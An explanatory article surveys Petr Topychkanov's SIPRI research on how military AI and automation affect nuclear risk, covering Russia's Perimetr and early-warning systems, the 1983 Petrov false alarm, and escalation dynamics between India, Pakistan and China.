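# Petr Topychkanov on artificial intelligence and nuclear risk in South Asia and Russia

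## Who is Petr Topychkanov, and what did he ask about AI?

Petr Topychkanov is a Russian researcher on nuclear weapons, arms control and South Asian security. In 2019 and 2020, at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and disarmament, he asked how the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) would affect the nuclear balance between India and Pakistan, and between India and China. Few specialists on the region had examined this question. He also wrote about automation in Russia's nuclear forces.

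India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Since then, each has enlarged its stockpile and worked on new ways to deliver the weapons, while also developing unmanned vehicles and cyberwarfare tools. Topychkanov was interested in how the nuclear programmes and these other technologies interact.

### Career

He came to the subject as a historian of South Asia. He studied at the Institute of Practical Oriental Studies and then at Moscow State University, where he earned a doctorate in history in 2009, according to his Carnegie Endowment staff profile. His dissertation was on the status of religious minorities in India and Pakistan. From 2006 to 2009 he taught the region's modern history at the university's Institute of Asian and African Studies. The profile lists Hindi and Urdu among his languages.

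Topychkanov began working on nuclear policy before he finished his doctorate. In 2006 he joined the Nonproliferation Program of the Carnegie Moscow Center, the Russian branch of an American think tank, and he stayed until 2017. From 2009 he was also a senior researcher at IMEMO, the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of World Economy and International Relations. He held a Stanton fellowship in nuclear security in 2010 and 2011, and in October 2010 he travelled to India and Pakistan to interview officials and experts. In 2014 he joined a group at IMEMO that works on information security.

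By 2019 he was a senior researcher in SIPRI's programme on nuclear disarmament and arms control. SIPRI's *Dr Petr Topychkanov*, an undated staff page, now describes him as an Associate Senior Researcher, head of IMEMO's section for new challenges in South and Southeast Asia, and an assistant professor at Moscow State University. IMEMO's *Roundtable "Prospects for Russian-Indian Relations in Military Technologies"* (2025) gives him the same IMEMO title as moderator of a discussion on 3 December 2025. Two months later, IMEMO's *Peter Topychkanov and Maria Khorolskaya in "New Results" program on RTVI TV* (2026) called him a senior researcher at its Center for International Security. He may hold both positions, or the institute may have reused an older title.

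### The vocabulary of deterrence

A state deters a nuclear attack by convincing its adversary that it would retaliate. For that it needs a second-strike capability, which is the ability to hit back with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. The standard example is a hidden submarine carrying ballistic missiles, which it could still launch if an enemy destroyed every base on land.

Counterforce is the attempt to take that ability away by attacking an adversary's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them, for example with a precise conventional missile aimed at a hardened launcher. A government that fears counterforce has a motive to disperse its weapons, build more of them, or in the worst case fire them before it loses them.

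Nuclear weapons that survive an attack are of little use if nobody can order or stop their launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces. It includes the link that would carry a prime minister's order to a missile unit. Early warning means detecting and assessing a possible missile attack. For example, when radar detects an object climbing from a test range, officers have a few minutes to decide whether it is a test, an attack or an equipment fault.

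Dual-capable weapons make that decision harder because they can carry either conventional or nuclear payloads. India's Mirage 2000H is one example. Topychkanov noted in an article for Carnegie that India had around 40 of these multipurpose fighters and that several publications mentioned them as possible nuclear carriers. An adversary who sees one take off cannot tell from its outline whether it is carrying a nuclear weapon.

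In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Topychkanov (2020) defined strategic stability as a state of affairs in which countries are confident that adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means. He borrowed the wording from the arms control analyst Pavel Podvig. Two states that each trust their submarines to stay hidden would meet the definition. First-strike stability is narrower. It requires only that neither side has reason to strike first or expects the other to do so, as when two governments in a border crisis both leave their missiles in storage.

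### South Asian deterrence before AI

Topychkanov had been applying these ideas to India and Pakistan for a decade before he wrote about AI. The Carnegie Moscow Center (2010) reported that he named three elements of strategic stability in the region at a seminar that November. Both sides had to accept mutually assured destruction, the prospect that each could destroy the other whoever fired first. They had to limit their offensive nuclear weapons to "credible minimum deterrence", the smallest force that would still deter an adversary. They also needed confidence-building measures (CBMs), such as hotlines, notifications and data exchanges, to keep mistrust from escalating a conflict.

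Topychkanov (2011) gave a longer account the next year in *Nuclear Weapons and Strategic Security in South Asia*. He started with a view common among experts in both countries, that nuclear weapons had served their main purpose by deterring a nuclear strike. He accepted this "nuclear optimism" only in that minimal sense and raised two objections to anything stronger. The first was that nuclear weapons had not prevented armed conflicts, including the 1999 fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir, and that such conflicts lowered the threshold of nuclear war. Senior experts at Indian think tanks told him that every terrorist attack in India linked to Pakistan lowered it further.

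His other objection was the lack of military parity. India spent about $34.8 billion on its armed forces in 2010, nearly seven times Pakistan's roughly $5.2 billion. The two were close only in how many nuclear warheads they could build. He cited estimates that India had enough weapons-grade plutonium for 75 to 110 warheads, and Pakistan enough plutonium and uranium for roughly 60 to 130. He argued that even this similarity meant little because the two states wanted their weapons for different purposes. India wanted to prevent the other side from using weapons of mass destruction, while Pakistan wanted to prevent a critical war of any kind, including one in which India used its larger conventional forces.

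Kargil is weaker evidence against the optimists than it first appears, because two nuclear-armed states fought a limited war without using nuclear weapons, roughly as an optimist would predict. Topychkanov later gave this point more weight. In the podcast *Has the Spread of Nuclear Weapons Added to Global Stability?*, an interview from his time at SIPRI, he said that the spread of nuclear weapons in South Asia had made conventional warfare there less intense. This is compatible with his earlier position, since wars can become smaller while each one still carries some chance of nuclear escalation. In 2011 he had already placed India and Pakistan in what specialists call a stability–instability situation, in which fear of a large war leaves room for small ones.

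Topychkanov worried about a war that nobody had chosen. Optimists and pessimists, he wrote, agreed that the leaders of India and Pakistan did not want to start a conflict that could end in a nuclear exchange, but they disagreed about the risk of accidents and misjudgement. The pessimists pointed to underdeveloped systems for controlling nuclear weapons and warning of missile attack. The optimists replied that neither country kept its arsenal ready for use in peacetime, and that preparing the weapons would take between a couple of hours and several weeks. Much of his later interest in AI relates to this dispute, since armed forces might hand warning and control to software, partly in the hope of acting faster.

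He also found the two doctrines ambiguous. India promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but many experts doubted that it would keep the promise under pressure, because at the time it had no missiles at sea to assure a second strike and was building defences against ballistic missiles. Pakistan refused to define its minimum deterrent as a fixed number, arguing that India's improving forces might pre-empt or intercept its own. The two governments had agreed to exchange lists of nuclear installations every January and not to attack them, to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, and to reduce the risk from nuclear accidents. None of these agreements provided for verification. India froze the wider dialogue after the 2008 terrorist attack on Mumbai.

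In 2011 he proposed conventional remedies: more openness about doctrine, mutual restraint with verification, and talks that included Kashmir and terrorism. He also wanted outside powers to bring India and Pakistan into the institutions that control nuclear trade, without discrimination but with conditions. He saw from the 2008 American nuclear agreement with India how hard it was to secure such conditions. The United States had wanted India to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests and to stop producing material for weapons, but got neither.

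By 2014 he was less hopeful. Arbatov, Dyakov and Topychkanov (2014) saw very few incentives or opportunities for India, Pakistan or outsiders to reduce the standoff, and no proposal that the leading nuclear powers would support even in theory. He did not attribute this to anything peculiar to the region. Topychkanov (2013) had argued that India and Pakistan, though special as states, did not differ much from other nuclear powers and knew the lessons of the cold war well enough without foreign instruction.

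### The SIPRI project

SIPRI's project "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability" ran for two years with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. It worked region by region, through workshops and volumes of essays. Vincent Boulanin edited the first volume, which SIPRI published in May 2019 and in which he, Amadae, Avin and colleagues covered the Euro-Atlantic region. Lora Saalman edited the second, on East Asia, which followed in October. Sri Lanka's Pathfinder Foundation co-hosted the South Asian workshop in Colombo on 25 and 26 February 2019, which led to the third volume in April 2020. The project ended with a final report that June.

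Topychkanov was the sole author of the first volume's chapter on autonomy in Russian nuclear forces. He edited the South Asian volume and wrote its introduction and one of its eight essays, "Artificial intelligence and strategic stability in South Asia: New horses for an old wagon?" Researchers and a retired admiral, from India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Russia and the Netherlands, wrote the other seven and drew their own conclusions. He wrote the final report, which recommends ways to reduce nuclear risk, with SIPRI colleagues.

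Topychkanov opened the South Asian volume by conceding that AI could seem a marginal or premature topic in a region whose main security problems were nuclear and conventional forces and cross-border terrorism. He thought it was neither, and cited a speech from more than 30 years earlier in which an Indian minister warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva about the combination of advanced electronics and nuclear explosives. The minister said that command and control systems "stand in danger of becoming increasingly automated". The speech shows that Indian diplomats noticed the problem early, but it only weakly supports the larger claim that information technology had shaped the region's view of security for decades, because India then had no nuclear arsenal to automate. SIPRI had published a book on arms and artificial intelligence as early as 1987.

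Other gaps in the literature were a better reason for the project. Most studies of AI and nuclear stability dealt with the United States and China. He observed that researchers in India and Pakistan generally avoided writing about nuclear use or nuclear security breaches in their own countries because such work could seem to expose vulnerabilities.

The South Asian volume kept the first volume's broad definition of "AI" as a catch-all term for computing techniques that solve complex problems once solvable only by human cognition. In practice, the project's authors mostly meant machine learning and autonomy. In machine learning, software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human intervention, using its sensors and programming. The definition predates the large language models behind today's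 chatbots and software agents.

A term this broad covers old equipment as well as new. Maaike Verbruggen, then a doctoral researcher in Brussels, pointed out in her chapter of Topychkanov's volume that air defence systems such as Patriot had recognised targets automatically for decades. She also described software that could search satellite images for mobile missile launchers, which affects a nuclear force's ability to hide far more directly than Patriot does. Claims that "AI" raises or lowers nuclear risk therefore mean little unless they specify the application. The term "nuclear weapon systems" was just as broad. It covered warheads, missiles, command, early warning, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means collecting and analysing information about an adversary's forces.

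### Which idea of stability fits South Asia

Scholars of South Asia disagree about whether a concept from the Soviet–American confrontation applies there at all. In his introduction, Topychkanov wrote that first-strike stability may still apply to the region today, but that the broader understanding of stability that developed after the cold war appears to have only limited application there.

His earlier findings help to explain why. First-strike stability depends on whether either of two nuclear-armed states has a reason to fire first. For India and Pakistan in 2011, his findings were mostly reassuring. Neither leadership wanted a nuclear exchange, and both countries stored warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them, which made a sudden attack difficult to prepare. The second reason has since weakened. By 2020 both states were developing nuclear-armed submarines,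 which have to carry their warheads with them on patrol.

Broader definitions of stability require much more, and South Asia met few of their conditions. India and Pakistan had no agreed limits on their arsenals, no verification and no conventional balance, and a terrorist group could start a crisis that neither government had planned. For such reasons, Topychkanov had preferred the looser term "strategic security" in 2011, when he wanted to cover politics and diplomacy as well as weapons. His use of "narrow" later changed. In the working paper, the narrow sense of strategic stability was the classic Soviet–American one, with assured retaliation on both sides and an acceptable ratio of offensive to defensive arms. He thought that India and Pakistan, with so many open disputes, had struggled to achieve even this, which requires more than first-strike stability does.

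Topychkanov noted that Indian authors object to the phrase "South Asia" in this context because it leaves out China, the nuclear threat that concerns India most. He largely agreed, because the idea of strategic stability in South Asia describes the position of Pakistan, whose nuclear doctrine centres on India, better than that of India, which has to deter both Pakistan and China.

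## What has he written about autonomy in Russian nuclear forces?

Topychkanov's main work on the subject is "Autonomy in Russian nuclear forces", a chapter in SIPRI's (2019) Euro-Atlantic volume. He argues that the Soviet Union, and later Russia, automated much of their missile defence, early warning and nuclear command but were reluctant to give machines a central role. He says they always kept a "human in the loop", a person whose decision the system needs before it can act. His own evidence casts doubt on this argument. In his conclusions he calls autonomy central both to early warning and to Perimetr, the back-up command system that Western writers call the Dead Hand, and the last step in his description of Perimetr involves no person.

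### Missile defence and early warning

Soviet automation began because people could not process radar data fast enough to intercept an incoming warhead. Engineers therefore planned from the start for computers to do most of the work. Topychkanov describes this need as the main driver of Soviet computer science from the early 1960s. By some estimates he cites, research on missile defence and early warning cost more than the Soviet missile and space programmes combined until the early 1970s.

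Topychkanov draws on an early 1970s report by General Ivan Anureev, a consultant to the General Staff, to describe what the computers did. The computers removed receiver noise by comparing many observations, and calculated each missile's altitude, direction, speed and arrival time. They could also set, in microseconds, the order in which the defences would hit a group of targets. Topychkanov counts nuclear-armed interceptors among such defences, so software was already making part of a decision about nuclear weapons, though a defensive one.

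The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and its 1974 protocol limited each superpower to defending a single region. The Soviet Union chose Moscow and shifted its priorities to offensive weapons, command systems and early warning. Its leaders doubted that their arsenal would survive an American counterforce strike, so they planned to launch as soon as the warning system reported American missiles in flight, a policy known as launch on warning. The radar and satellite network they planned in 1972 collected data automatically. In a real attack, operators would have had little time to analyse the data and almost none to check it independently. The network never reached its planned capacity and produced many false alarms.

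### The Petrov case

The best-known false alarm came at about half past midnight on 26 September 1983, when Oko, a satellite system that tracked missiles by their hot exhaust, reported five missiles flying from the United States towards the Soviet Union. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of monitoring the system, and his team compared the alert with other intelligence but could not establish whether it was false. Petrov reported a false alarm anyway. According to the project's final report by Topychkanov and his colleagues (SIPRI 2020), Petrov knew the system's technical limits and thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

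Topychkanov's chapter is more restrained than popular accounts that credit Petrov with saving the world. Petrov had no authority to launch anything; his job was to interpret the screen and report to his commanders. Oko was one of several sources of warning, and it later emerged that the others did not support the alert. Topychkanov still judged that the risk of a wrong order after a false alarm was high at the time. His account is inconsistent, however. In the main text he writes that Oko showed a massive attack and that Petrov could not double-check the data, but in a box immediately after it he describes five missiles and a cross-check. The number of missiles matters because it was Petrov's reason for doubting the alert.

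The episode is good evidence that an automated warning system can be wrong and that a person can catch the error by using knowledge the sensors lack, but it does not show that the person will do so. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, reported on crisis exercises with experts from five nuclear powers, who wanted separate warning systems that did not all depend on the same AI data. Saltini also recorded the remark that a human in the loop guarantees nothing if that human cannot work out that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. The Irregular Warfare Center points out that Petrov also understood how Oko worked and how it could fail. An official who receives a probability from a neural network may be unable to reconstruct how the software arrived at it.

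Oko's designers put less trust in operators. Leonid Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher who served in the Soviet air force, writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) that they first planned a visual channel through which an operator would help evaluate the missile situation, but later eliminated it. They argued that highly qualified professionals had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be emotional. In the system Ryabikhin describes, threat levels change automatically, but the operator can argue that a warning is mistaken and should go no further.

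### How Perimetr works

Early warning helps leaders to act before missiles land. Perimetr is for the case in which they do not act in time. The Soviet government ordered its development in 1974, and it entered service in 1985. Topychkanov describes the sequence as follows:

1. A person puts the system on alert, or it goes on alert by itself when sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space confirm a nuclear attack.
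2. It sends the General Staff a request for a yes or a no. If the president is alive and reachable, the General Staff puts the question to him and returns his answer.
3. If no answer comes, the request goes to the Cheget, the "nuclear briefcase" that forms part of the normal command system.
4. If that also brings no answer, the request goes to any command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles.
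5. If nobody answers, Perimetr initiates retaliation.

In Ryabikhin's account, the system then launches command missiles that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly, they relay the launch order to the surviving missiles in silos and submarines.

Topychkanov stresses that authorised commanders can see every change in the system's status and cancel it at any stage. But Perimetr is meant for situations where those commanders are dead or cut off, and their silence then counts as permission, so human control is limited to a chance to object. The main protection against a mistake is the requirement that sensors confirm a nuclear attack, which is why he found it hard to imagine a conventional or cyber attack setting the system off. Oko's failure is not direct evidence against this safeguard, since an explosion on one's own territory is easier to detect than a distant launch.

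In the final SIPRI report, which he co-wrote a year later, the account of Perimetr ends differently, with a person making the last decision. This account follows *The Dead Hand*, a book by the journalist David Hoffman. The system checks whether someone has switched it on, whether a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil and whether the link to the General Staff's war room has been lost. If all three conditions hold, authority passes to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker. The report also mentions a purpose that would make Perimetr a restraint, which is to assure leaders of retaliation so that they have less reason to fire early on an uncertain warning.

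Both versions have appeared under Topychkanov's name, and other specialists doubt that the complete Perimetr system ever ran. He cites two conflicting accounts and does not choose between them. The book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* says that only the command missiles went into operation, while Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Rocket Forces and the General Staff, described a fully working system in 2009. Ryabikhin regards most of what is said about Perimetr as rumour.

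Perimetr's existence is better documented. Russia froze the system in 1995, and in 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed that it was operational again. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, report that a regiment at Yurya has recently replaced its Sirena command module with the Sirena-M, which they believe to be a back-up transmitter of launch codes with no nuclear warhead. This fits the descriptions of command missiles but provides no information about the software that might decide when to launch them. Ryabikhin mentions an unconfirmed claim that AI runs at the core of Perimetr. Topychkanov and his co-authors concluded that public reports were not enough to determine how far the system's upgrades involved AI.

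### From retaliation to pre-emption

Topychkanov's most speculative argument is that Perimetr might be losing its purpose. The Soviet Union had 39,197 nuclear warheads in 1985; Russia had about 6,850 in 2018, of which 1,420 were operationally deployed. An American first strike would destroy some of these and missile defences might stop others, so he thought too few would remain for mass retaliation. He drew on a November 2018 interview with Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Esin expected Perimetr to become ineffective if the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and deployed the banned missiles in Europe.

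From this Topychkanov inferred that Russia might shift from a defensive posture to an offensive one based on a limited pre-emptive nuclear strike. Leaders who plan to strike first have little need, at the start of a war, for a system that retaliates after they are dead. They would need weapons suited to limited use, and he expected autonomy to move from warning and retaliation systems to those weapons.

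He drew a stronger conclusion from the figures than they support. Total stockpiles include short-range weapons and reserves, and he never says how many warheads a mass retaliation requires. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia had about 704 warheads on submarine-launched missiles in March 2026. Retaliation with even a small share of those would be catastrophic.

His example of a weapon for limited use was Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that President Vladimir Putin presented in 2018. *Russia Showcases Nuclear Capabilities*, published by the American think tank Jamestown Foundation, describes it as roughly the size of a small submarine and able to carry multi-megaton warheads and devastate a coast. That makes it an odd example, because such a weapon is easier to imagine in retaliation than in limited first use.

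Topychkanov's question about how to control Poseidon has held up better. In theory, people supervise the submarine-launched drone throughout its mission through antennas that trail behind it. But in combat the connection might fail, and using it might reveal the drone's position. He did not see how Russia could keep the drone both hidden and under secure control.

### Stefanovich's account

Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian contributor to the South Asian volume that Topychkanov edited in 2020, looked more closely at machine learning. He distinguished AI that helps commanders decide from AI on board a weapon, because the two have different safeguards against error.

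He thought software at headquarters could estimate the scale, origin and possible intentions of an attack, forecast the damage and prepare a response. It could also pick out targets in images and locate their weak points, which would help planners allocate warheads and choose their yields. Software on board re-entry vehicles could steer them more precisely. The Avangard hypersonic glider especially needs this because the plasma that forms around it in the atmosphere interferes with outside signals. AI could also make a decoy behave like a warhead, or make a real warhead change course at random to evade interception.

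Most of this describes what the technology could do. The research he cited was more modest. In 2015, a group proposed an automated system for supplying mobile missile units. In 2018, another group built a neural network to predict the remaining working life of the Rocket Forces' equipment and tested it on non-military equipment. Neither example shows that the armed forces adopted the software.

Stefanovich wrote that people remained in Perimetr's decision-making loop at all times, but that a fully automated launch was technically feasible and parts of the necessary system might already exist. He wrote that Russia might again consider pre-delegation, or giving Perimetr advance authority to launch, if strategic stability deteriorated quickly, for example because American intermediate-range missiles arrived in Europe.

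Stefanovich and Topychkanov relied on the same interview with Esin but drew different conclusions. Topychkanov expected new missiles in Europe to make Perimetr less important, while Stefanovich thought they might lead Russia to give it more authority. Esin spoke of replacing launch under attack with a doctrine of pre-emptive strike, which is closer to Topychkanov's reading. The two forecasts are compatible, since a government that fears for its arsenal could plan to strike first and also prepare for its own destruction, but one former commander's opinion is weak evidence for either.

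Stefanovich's warning about human judgement does not depend on such a forecast. A person may still assess the situation, make the decision and launch the weapon while relying only on data from machines. Topychkanov's history suggests that Soviet warning officers were already close to relying on machines in this way. Software that also interprets an adversary's intentions would increase that reliance, because it would give the officer a conclusion as well as a track on a screen.

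### Automated or automatic?

Russian officers have since said publicly what role they think people should have. Oleg Shakirov collected their views in the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a survey based mainly on Russian military and international relations journals. Shakirov reports that Karakayev calls the system for delivering combat orders automated rather than automatic, because it requires human input and does not act by itself. Karakayev also rejects the idea that better AI will make human duty shifts unnecessary.

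Topychkanov and his SIPRI co-authors used the words differently, noting that "automatic" usually describes a machine that mechanically follows fixed steps and that experts dispute the boundaries between the terms. By that definition, the three-condition test in Hoffman's account of Perimetr is automatic, even if an officer in a bunker acts on the result. Karakayev's statement therefore does not settle what would happen if nobody answered.

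The label "AI" causes similar trouble. According to the NATO Defense College, Vasily Burenok, who heads a Russian military research institute, has complained that it is fashionable to call any automated command system "AI". In a paper reported by Fox News, the analyst Samuel Bendett infers from Perimetr's survival that Russia prefers semi-automatic systems to fully automated ones. He may be right, though militaries can also keep old equipment out of inertia.

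*Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* describes how Russian early-warning radars automatically registered a North Korean launch in March 2022, but personnel analysed the missile's parameters before deciding whether the detection was valid. Shakirov adds that the Don-2N radar near Moscow can track more than 100 complex ballistic targets automatically, but an operator must press a button to launch the interceptors. The operator's role qualifies Topychkanov's description of missile defence as fully automated. However, this evidence comes from officials with a reason to reassure, and a foreign test is an easier case than a suspected attack on Russia.

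Topychkanov had concluded that the warning system had degraded since the Soviet collapse and that launch on warning was no longer central to Russian plans. The first point was already becoming outdated when he published it. Two months later, Ryabikhin described investment in both the ground-based and space-based parts of the system after its decline in the 1990s. On the second point, Kristensen and colleagues note that Russia's 2024 nuclear policy lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for possible nuclear use, but they could not tell whether the military had changed its plans.

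The ordinary chain of command still includes several people. Kristensen and colleagues write that only Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff are believed to hold nuclear briefcases, and that one of the other two must co-sign Putin's order. Russia rehearsed launch authorisation in an exercise on 22 October 2025. According to the Jamestown Foundation, each official adds digits to a code as it passes down the chain, and automated systems in the units then unlock the warheads, all within 15 to 20 minutes. Part of that description comes from a 1991 newspaper, so it is weaker evidence for today's codes than for the exercise.

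Automation is easier to observe in the defences around Russia's missiles than in the systems that command them. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia is fitting its silo complexes with Dym-2, a defence system with automated grenade launchers and remote-controlled machine guns. Shakirov says it can operate autonomously or under human control. Topychkanov had listed the protection of nuclear sites among the promising areas for autonomy, but did not elaborate.

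### Poseidon and Burevestnik since 2025

Poseidon has moved closer to service. Putin announced successful trials in late October 2025, and on 1 November Russia launched the first Khabarovsk-class submarine, built to carry the drone. The submarine still had to undergo sea trials. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the navy plans to deploy up to 32 Poseidons on four submarines. Stefanovich suggested in 2020 that the drone might be used for surveillance or minelaying instead of nuclear delivery, but in 2025 Russia described it as a strategic nuclear weapon.

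Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Topychkanov's chapter did not cover, raises the same control problem in the air. Kristensen and colleagues count nearly a dozen failed tests, including one after which five scientists and two soldiers died trying to recover the missile from the sea. Russia then reported a 15-hour, 14,000-kilometre flight in October 2025. Dmitry Kornev, a Russian military analyst, believes the missile could stay airborne for months until it receives orders. If so, commanders would need a communication link that works throughout that time without revealing the missile's position. The published accounts of the tests do not explain how either weapon would receive an order to attack or turn back.

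## How could military AI lead to nuclear escalation in South Asia?

In his own chapter of the 2020 volume, Topychkanov argued that AI would aggravate South Asia's existing dangers, but he did not expect it to start a nuclear war there by itself. He identified two risks that he considered near-term. Immature sensors might report a nonexistent attack, and an unmanned vehicle able to carry a nuclear weapon might look like the start of an attack. He gives these risks a single paragraph, so readers have to piece together much of the reasoning from the rest of the chapter and from the other contributors.

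### How South Asia differs from the cold war

Topychkanov begins by adapting a list of conditions that made Soviet–American deterrence stable from a 2009 study by the analyst James Russell. The superpowers accepted rough parity and the fact that each could destroy the other, agreed to control their offensive weapons, and built enough forces to retaliate after any first strike. They also had communication links for crises, adopted confidence-building measures, and accepted that they would still be rivals.

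Topychkanov thought mutual destruction was the closest match. In his view, India and Pakistan implicitly accepted strategic parity even though their forces differed. This is hard to reconcile with his 2011 paper, where he gave the lack of military parity as a main reason for doubting that nuclear weapons had made the region safe. The two views are compatible if parity means only that each side could do unbearable damage to the other, but he did not say so. Under the heading of parity, he returned to the dispute between nuclear optimists and pessimists instead of comparing the two countries' forces.

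Arms control was the clearest difference, since India and Pakistan had no process for limiting their arsenals. Officials Topychkanov interviewed in New Delhi and Islamabad in October 2011 gave similar reasons. They said that each side already knew roughly what the other could build, and that a policy of minimum deterrence left no motive for a race. The stockpiles have nevertheless grown. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, cites SIPRI estimates of 190 Indian and 170 Pakistani warheads in January 2026. Both exceed the highest figures Topychkanov gave in 2011 for the number of warheads each country had the material to make. Topychkanov added that Pakistan would like an arms control agreement with India, but India worried more about China's arsenal, and China had no interest in exchanging data with India.

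He considered the record on confidence-building measures slightly better. Besides the unverified agreements on nuclear installations, missile tests and accidents, India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to move the hotline between their directors general of military operations to a fibre-optic link.

### What AI would do on each step

Topychkanov set out an escalation ladder, based on a 2011 study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and described a role for AI at every step.

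| Step | What happens | What AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement and rivalry | Manoeuvring and military signals before a crisis | Autonomous ISR helps leaders assess the adversary; deploying dual-capable weapons, some of them autonomous, sends a signal |
| "Hot" warfare | Covert operations or surgical strikes | Autonomous ISR supports covert operations; combat drones play a key part in attacks |
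| Conventional war | Mobilisation and a precautionary nuclear alert | The same, while both sides rely more on nuclear early warning and strategic command |
| Major conventional war | Full mobilisation, air strikes on military targets and a full nuclear alert | As on the step before |
| Nuclear use | Anything from a demonstration shot to all-out attacks on cities | Early warning, missile defence, nuclear command and any autonomous parts of the arsenal operate fully |

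He warned that a real crisis might not escalate in this order. In earlier crises, nuclear signalling had come during or even before "hot" warfare, and some experts feared that short-range nuclear weapons would be used near the start of a war.

Topychkanov wrote that autonomous systems offered "a supporting capability" for the time being. He saw no decisive role for fully automated strategic command in the foreseeable future, because research in China, India and Pakistan was at too early a stage. Some of the relevant systems might take decades to arrive, while others might come sooner. China was already building space-based early warning with Russian help, and India was following the same path.

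### False alarms

Topychkanov's more developed worry is that sensors used for early warning, ISR or missile defence could falsely indicate an attack by a neighbouring adversary. Leaders might believe the warning and respond with a preventive or pre-emptive nuclear strike.

Even a good sensor can mislead, as the following example shows. Its numbers are invented and do not come from Topychkanov or his contributors. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, or about once every three years, and that the chance of an attack on a quiet day is 1 in 10,000. Ten million such days would include 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. The other 9,999,000 days would produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 990 of the 10,989 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean about a 9% chance of attack.

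If a crisis raised the chance of attack that day to 1 in 100, the same alarm from the same equipment would mean about a 91% chance of attack. Officers would be right to take it far more seriously, but one in 11 such alarms would still be false.

That calculation also assumes that the sensor works as well in a crisis as in peacetime. Jamming, decoys and crowded skies could make false alarms more common. If false alarms occurred on 1 day in 20, the 91% would fall to about 17%. A commander who still trusted the peacetime record would then badly overestimate the danger.

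A second sensor helps if it is independent. If an equally good one raised no alarm during the crisis, the 91% would drop to about 9%. Topychkanov argues that South Asia's geography leaves no time for this check.

### Ten-minute flights and stored warheads

Malinda Meegoda, a Sri Lankan contributor to the volume, writes that ballistic missiles in the region have a flight time of under ten minutes. The figure supports the point about double-checking but makes the last step of Topychkanov's argument harder to accept, because neither country could launch a nuclear missile within ten minutes if it stored its warheads separately. The nuclear optimists Topychkanov cited in 2011 had relied on the delay from separate storage.

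In Pakistan, according to Saima Aman Sial, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS) in Islamabad, the commanders of the strategic forces hold the missiles and aircraft but not the warheads. The Strategic Plans Division, the secretariat of the National Command Authority chaired by the prime minister, controls the warheads centrally. Sial describes this as an answer to the "always–never dilemma", in which leaders want weapons that always work on their order and never without it. SIPRI's figures for January 2025, which Akhtar reproduces, still list every Indian and Pakistani warhead as stored rather than deployed.

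A false alarm in peacetime is therefore unlikely to cause an immediate nuclear launch, but it could cause an alert. If one government dispersed its launchers and joined warheads to missiles, the other might detect the activity by satellite and take it for preparation to attack. This inadvertent escalation would take hours or days, leaving time for a telephone call. Keeping warheads and missiles apart is weakest as a safeguard at higher levels of escalation, when a precautionary or full nuclear alert may already have joined them and the crisis has made any alarm more believable.

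Submarines weaken the safeguard further. Sial writes that Pakistan's plan to deploy nuclear weapons at sea will turn a recessed deterrent into a ready arsenal, because a submarine cannot keep its warheads in a separate depot. Control would then depend on procedures, equipment and the crew. But a government that trusts its submarines to survive has less reason to respond immediately to an uncertain alarm.

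Which effect is stronger depends on whether the submarines can stay hidden, and AI might help to find them. Maaike Verbruggen describes software that improves the detection of underwater objects. Sial fears that unmanned underwater vehicles could end the submarine's status as the ultimate deterrent, although she thinks this may be some way off for South Asia. The question is still partly hypothetical for Pakistan because its submarine-launched cruise missile, the Babur-3, remained in development in June 2026, according to Akhtar.

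### Autonomous vehicles that might carry nuclear weapons

The other near-term risk Topychkanov identified was that a neighbour might fear a surprise nuclear attack if China, India or Pakistan deployed an autonomous platform that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. He does not explain what autonomy adds to this risk, given that neighbours already cannot tell which kind of weapon a crewed Mirage is carrying. Perhaps an unmanned vehicle could wait near a border for longer and would have no crew on board to respond to a warning to turn back. Verbruggen's chapter gives evidence that other nuclear powers were cautious. France and the United States had said that, for now, they would keep crews on all their nuclear missions, even in aircraft that could fly without them.

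In his concluding chapter, Topychkanov extended this argument to armed robots in disputed territory. Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired Indian rear admiral, had proposed "robotic sentinels" for India's borders to reduce the risk to soldiers. Topychkanov agreed that they would reduce that risk, but thought they could also lower the threshold for using force, since a neighbour might see their deployment as aggression.

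### Threats from non-nuclear weapons

Military AI can also make a state fear for its nuclear forces even if no nuclear weapon uses AI. Verbruggen makes this case most fully. Conventional weapons with better guidance could destroy hardened launchers that once required a nuclear strike. Faster planning leaves civilian leaders less time to intervene. Attacks on satellites or computer networks could disable nuclear command as well as conventional forces, and the victim might not know which the attacker meant to hit.

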